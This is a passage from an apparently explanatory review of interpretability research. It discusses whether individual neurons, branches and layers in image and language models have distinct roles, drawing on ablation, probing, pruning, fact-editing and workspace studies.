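A neuron's role can be simpler to describe by its output than by the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John", both in the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and as the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate it mix computer security with the Bible, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention "John".

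The 1% figure, however, measures what a neuron adds on a given occasion, so the John neuron passes even though it responds to two unrelated subjects. The figure therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one role, and it isn't a direct test of Goodfire's descriptions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread across them but its parts can still be interpreted.

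*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) uses selected neurons to detect harmful text and steer models. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons thus share the weakness of autoencoder features at detection, but they are already part of the model and don't need to be trained separately.

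### Networks with mostly zero weights

All these methods try to explain networks that nobody designed to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

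In one task, the models, which had learned to continue Python code, had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in an early layer did most of the initial processing. One was active for any quotation mark, while the other was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determined which mark came next. These neurons are close to an engineer's idea of specialised parts, since each has a role that can be described in one sentence and a short, visible path to the output.

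To isolate such circuits, the researchers pruned each model by fixing as many components as possible at their average values while keeping task error low. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well overall.

Making the weights sparser reduces what a model of a given size can do. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. They estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability. The readable neurons in these networks show that training can produce specialised neurons when connections are scarce, but they are weak evidence about ordinary networks, which have many more connections.

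In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori questions whether even these circuits reflect how the full model works. He reproduced the main results, but found that the same pruning method could also produce a circuit with low error on a nonsensical task. There is no reason to expect the full model to contain a mechanism for such a task, so the pruning must have assembled one from available parts. He also found that some attention patterns that were important in the full model were missing from the pruned one.

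Pruning searches for whichever parts give the right answers once everything else is fixed, so the resulting circuit can match the model's answers without working in the same way. Arora and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it ranks neurons by their estimated contribution in the intact model instead of searching for a set that performs well alone. But their faithfulness score also compares only the final preference for one verb over another, and different mechanisms could produce the same preference.

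## Whether layers and groups of units have distinct jobs

The neurons included in a circuit depend on the search used to find it. But designers fix a layer's boundaries before training, so researchers can test its role without first deciding which units to include. A layer is also closer in scale to a brain area than a single unit is.

### From edges to objects

The first layer of an image network trained on photographs nearly always learns to detect blobs of colour and stripes of a particular width and angle (Gabor filters). The last layer is specific to the task by design. Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, credit Zeiler and Fergus with the general picture that features change from low-level to high-level with depth.

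In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured where in a network features change from general to task-specific. They randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the new network was as accurate as the original B network, the copied layers were general enough to serve both tasks.

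However, accuracy could also drop because new upper layers don't work well with any frozen lower layers. As a control, the researchers also copied layers from the B network and retrained the upper layers on B itself.

| Last layer copied | Copied from the same task | Copied from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | no loss | almost no loss |
| 3 | some loss | slight loss |
| 4 or 5 | the largest loss | larger loss, mostly from the copying itself |
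| 6 or 7 | almost no loss | larger loss, mostly because the features are specific to the other task |

The original B network was right 62.5% of the time. If, for example, a control network scored 60% and the matching transfer network scored 57%, copying would account for 2.5 points of the loss and the specificity of the features for the other 3.

In the middle of the network, the new layers could not recover the solution that the original layers had reached by training together. Yosinski and colleagues call this fragile co-adaptation. It suggests that neighbouring middle layers share a job, so the question of what layer 4 does by itself may have no good answer.

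Whether a layer counts as general also depends on which tasks are compared. ImageNet has 13 kinds of cat, and a random split leaves six or seven in each half, so even a cat detector in a late layer is useful for both halves. Features transferred less well when one half contained man-made things and the other contained natural things.

### Networks with separate paths

Some networks divide a layer into branches, which are groups of units that can't exchange information until the branches rejoin in a later layer. AlexNet's designers split its early layers in two to train it on two processors. One branch developed black-and-white Gabor filters and the other developed colour detectors, although nobody had assigned these roles. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same division appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, split the early layers of other networks or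 train on photographs of places.

They found clearer examples in InceptionV1. In one layer, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 units. If the units were distributed at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 100 million. In the next layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 units contains all 30 of the units for curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes, including the curve detector that Cammarata studied by hand. The odds against this happening by chance are more than 10²⁰ to one. The researchers noticed these patterns while browsing the units, so the calculations overstate the evidence, but no reasonable correction would make chance a plausible explanation.

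Both branches use larger filters (5 by 5) than their neighbours, which might explain why particular features formed in them. Voss and colleagues argue that filter size alone can't explain why one branch specialised in colour and the other in curves, because the two layers are adjacent and contain fairly similar features.

Voss and colleagues attribute this specialisation to a feedback loop during training. If the first half of a branch happens to have a few curve detectors, the second half can most easily learn shapes made of curves, which in turn favours more curve detectors in the first half. Branches may also bring out a division that exists without them. In versions of InceptionV1 with undivided early layers, colour was the main factor in which first-layer units connected strongly to which second-layer units, and the fineness of the pattern appeared to be the second. When the researchers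 split the first layer of a small network into four branches, the branches differed in both colour and fineness.

The curve branch contains all the curve-related units in its layer, but about two-thirds of its units do something else, such as detecting boundaries, eyes or fur. Voss and colleagues located the selective units but did not remove any branches, so their work leaves open what the network would lose without those units.

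### Deleting and resetting layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) removed parts of trained networks in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. In a 15-layer network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. In a residual network with 54 blocks, deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image, and deleting one of those had only a modest effect.

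The residual connections explain much of this difference, since the next block still receives everything that earlier blocks have added. Veit and colleagues go further and describe the network as a collection of paths. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, and an input x, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

In a network with two blocks, information can go through both, either one or neither, which gives four paths. A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. After the researchers deleted ten blocks, about a thousandth of the paths remained, yet the network still classified about 80% of photographs correctly in a ten-category task. Accuracy also declined gradually when they shuffled the order of the blocks. If each block did one step of a fixed sequence, such as finding edges before shapes, shuffling them should have made accuracy collapse.

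However, the paths are not separate networks. In the formula, f₂ takes the sum of x and f₁(x) as its input, and because f₂ is nonlinear, its output can't be split into one part from x and another from f₁(x). The number of surviving paths is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the network's computation survives. A block may also seem dispensable because other blocks duplicate its work, as with the redundant snow units.

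Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, intervened more gently by returning one layer of a trained network to the exact random weights it had before training. They call a layer "critical" if this severely harms the network's performance and "ambient" if it makes little difference.

In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. But giving any layer a fresh set of random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. This network can therefore do without what an ambient layer learned, but it still needs that layer's original random values. The later layers have learned to use information mixed in that particular way, and a different mixture scrambles it.

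Networks had more critical layers when the task was harder for them, either because the dataset was harder or because the network was narrower. In convolutional networks without residual connections, the critical layers were near the input. Residual networks had them throughout, often at the start of a stage, where the image shrinks and the residual connection can't copy its input unchanged.

As with single units, testing layers one at a time was a misleading guide to their combined importance. Layers that were individually ambient were generally not ambient together. Zhang and colleagues could still reset about half of them at once if they chose carefully, for example every other block. They also trained networks in which most residual blocks either kept their random starting weights or were absent.

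| Error on test images | Normal network | One block reset after training (average) | Most blocks never trained | Most blocks absent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last two columns test whether a network needs the layers, because the remaining layers could adapt during training. The extra blocks were nearly unnecessary for classifying small photographs into ten categories, but leaving them out raised the error by 7 to 10 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. A layer with no important job on one task may therefore have one on another, even in networks of the same design.

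No layer seems to specialise in memorised examples. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reset the weights of one layer at a time to their values from earlier in training, then measured how this changed the network's predictions for training images with deliberately wrong labels. Resetting the final layers had little effect on these predictions, and the layers that mattered for them were similar to those that mattered for correctly labelled images.

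### A pipeline in BERT?

Before neural networks became standard, programs for analysing language usually labelled each word's part of speech, then worked out the grammar, and then the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, found a similar order in the layers of BERT.

They trained probes on eight labelling tasks, first giving each probe only the word embeddings and then adding BERT's 24 layers one at a time. If Δₗ is the improvement from adding layer l, the average layer at which the probe gets the answer is

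expected layer = Σ l·Δₗ / Σ Δₗ

For example, if the first three layers improve a score by 6, 4 and 2 points and the rest add nothing, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2)/12, or about 1.7. For a second measure, the probe had access to all the layers at once and learned how much weight to give each. On both measures, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

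The two measures gave different results for individual layers. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think this is because many examples can be guessed early from shallow clues. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly all of them. The order also holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified Toronto as a city, and reclassified it as a sports team only after detecting that it was what got "smoked".

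Tenney and colleagues warn that a probe can find information in BERT but can't show how BERT uses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested how BERT uses such information by removing it. They trained a probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new probes until none could do better than guessing. They then measured how well BERT predicted words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

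| Property removed from the last layer | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted correctly after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's normal accuracy was about 94%, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict. A probe could easily detect where phrases start, but the last step of BERT's prediction didn't use that information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to the prediction (0.085). *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the procedure and found somewhat different numbers but the same overall pattern.

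When Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer of BERT at a time, parts of speech mattered most in layer 11 of 12, whereas the pipeline would put them near the start. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and in layer 12. The order of the pipeline therefore depends on whether one measures where information is readable or where it is used, and on whether the word is hidden.

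Their layer-by-layer results are harder to interpret because the method removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and later layers often made the information detectable again. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers reduced a later probe's accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. Layer 11 may look important partly because so few layers come after it to recover the lost information.

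Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the original probes in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* and concluded that the pipeline "lacks conclusive empirical support". They agree that BERT's structure reflects language, but think layers alone are too crude to describe it, because the results also vary with a word's position and the random start of training.

### Skipping and swapping layers in language models

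As expected from their residual connections, larger language models tolerate the loss of layers much as residual image networks do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy without retraining, except when the first or last layers were changed. Lad and colleagues proposed that a model works in four broad stages: it assembles tokens into words and phrases, builds up features, forms candidate predictions and finally refines the choice.

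Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removed runs of adjacent layers, choosing runs whose input and output were most alike. With brief retraining after the removal, some models could lose up to about half their layers before their scores on question-answering tests collapsed. These tests mainly require stored knowledge and a choice among a few options, so they could miss damage to other abilities.

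In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun and colleagues looked for that kind of damage by skipping some middle layers, reversing their order or running them in parallel. The models could still answer many questions, but mathematics and reasoning suffered more than simpler tasks. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of a single one was far worse than skipping some of them. The middle layers therefore seem to share a format that lets each use the output of any other, but they also seem to make different contributions, which tolerance of swapping alone would not reveal.

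If so many layers are dispensable, deep models may not be using their depth to build long chains of computation. Csordás and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) by skipping one layer and measuring how the computations in every later layer changed. In the second half of the models, the layers depended very little on one another, but nearly all of them still appeared to matter for the current word. They therefore seem to make separate adjustments to the same prediction.

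They also trained linear maps to predict each layer of a deep model from each layer of a shallower one. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 10 of a 20-layer model would correspond to layer 20 of a 40-layer one. The deeper model seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. Tenney and colleagues had noticed a similar spread when comparing BERT's 12-layer and 24-layer versions. A role such as resolving coreference may therefore belong to a relative depth, and each layer of a deeper model would perform a smaller part of it.

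*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same under-use of depth in the Qwen-2.5 models across sizes, training methods and levels of difficulty, but it describes some of its measures as unstable.

### Self-repair

Removing a layer can also change what the other layers do. Suppose a layer adds 3 points directly to the score for "Paris". Removing it might lower the score by only 1 point, because later layers now add 2 points more than before. An experimenter who looked only at the final score would underestimate the layer's normal contribution by two-thirds. With the three snow units, by contrast, removing one did not change what the others contributed.

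*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports that when an attention layer was removed from a language model, a later attention layer often took over part of its effect. Late MLP layers also compensated, because they normally lower the score of the leading answer and did so less after the removal. The model had been trained without dropout, so nothing obvious in its training would have encouraged it to compensate for missing parts.

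Some self-repair needs no backup component. Language models rescale the residual stream before reading from it, roughly by dividing it by its own length. If removing a layer shortens the stream from 10 to 9, the model divides by 9 instead of 10, which makes everything else in the stream about 11% larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this rescaling accounts for part of the self-repair seen when single attention heads are removed, and that the repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts.

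### Locating a fact and editing it

Patching avoids some of these problems because it restores activations instead of removing them. Meng and colleagues used a version of it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the editing method ROME. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They then added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought the prediction back.

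Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model was especially effective at the last token of the subject ("Needle"). Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has read its name. They restored about ten neighbouring MLP layers together to get a clear effect, so they located a range of depths rather than a single layer. ROME edits the model within this range.

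Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing results for a fact were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. If the fact were stored where tracing locates it, that layer should be the best place to change it.

An edit can work at many depths because it supplies the new answer itself, as with the knowledge neurons, and the residual stream can carry that answer to the output. Hase and colleagues' result removes what had seemed the best confirmation of tracing, though tracing could still be right about how facts are normally retrieved.

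### Borrowing a test from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing a person's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the same comparison to 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). They ran both kinds of text through each model and selected the units, 1% or less of the total, whose responses to sentences most consistently exceeded their responses to made-up words.

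Setting these units to zero severely reduced the models' performance on language tests, while zeroing the same number of random units reduced it far less. The selected units also predicted activity in the language areas of the human brain better than random units did. These results are evidence of both selectivity and dependence, which most of the single-neuron studies lacked.

Random units are a weak comparison, though, as they were for the knowledge neurons. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units from the outputs of whole transformer blocks, so the units are coordinates of the residual stream. If the selection favoured the few coordinates with unusually large values, setting them to zero might severely impair a model regardless of what they represented.

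The comparison also can't show that the units handle only language. A person with damaged language areas may still be able to do arithmetic or plan a route, which is a major reason for calling those areas specialised. But a language model receives every problem as text, so removing units it needs for reading would probably ruin its arithmetic too. Neuroscientists also find the language areas in broadly similar places in most people, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found groups of units for reasoning and social understanding in only some of the models. Their results support the brain-area analogy in the limited sense that a small, identifiable group of units matters much more for language than its size would suggest.

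### The depth at which unspoken words appear

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a division of labour by depth in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions that make a model likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer l, they calculated how a small change to the residual stream h would change the final layer's stream at the same position and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

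J = average of (change in final h) / (change in h at layer l)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and converting the result into word scores as the model does at its final layer gives a ranked list of words. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply.

The lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to 92, they contained abstract concepts that often persisted from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switched to the word the model was about to produce. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle layers a workspace, after the theory that the brain makes some information available to many specialised processes at once. At any position, the workspace held about 25 of these word directions, which accounted for less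 than 10% of the variation in activations.

To test whether the model needs these directions, they removed the ten most active ones at each position. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and continue most ordinary text. Its accuracy on questions that require several unstated steps fell to near zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results. This uneven damage resembles the effects of a local brain injury more closely than the general failure that AlKhamissi and colleagues produced does, although the removed directions are spread over many layers.

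The boundaries between the bands partly depend on the method. At the final layer, J changes nothing, so the lists there must match the model's predictions. In the early layers, the relation between activations and later words may vary too much across prompts for an average to capture. Gurnee and colleagues accept that part of the model's workspace could lie earlier than their method can detect. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is an outside commentary by two neuroscientists, who discussed Anthropic's results with its researchers but did not repeat the measurements.

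One experiment located the first boundary without using J. The researchers replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings, varied the mix from all of one to all of the other, and tracked the model's activations at that position. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This makes it more likely that there is a real change at this depth, at least for country names.
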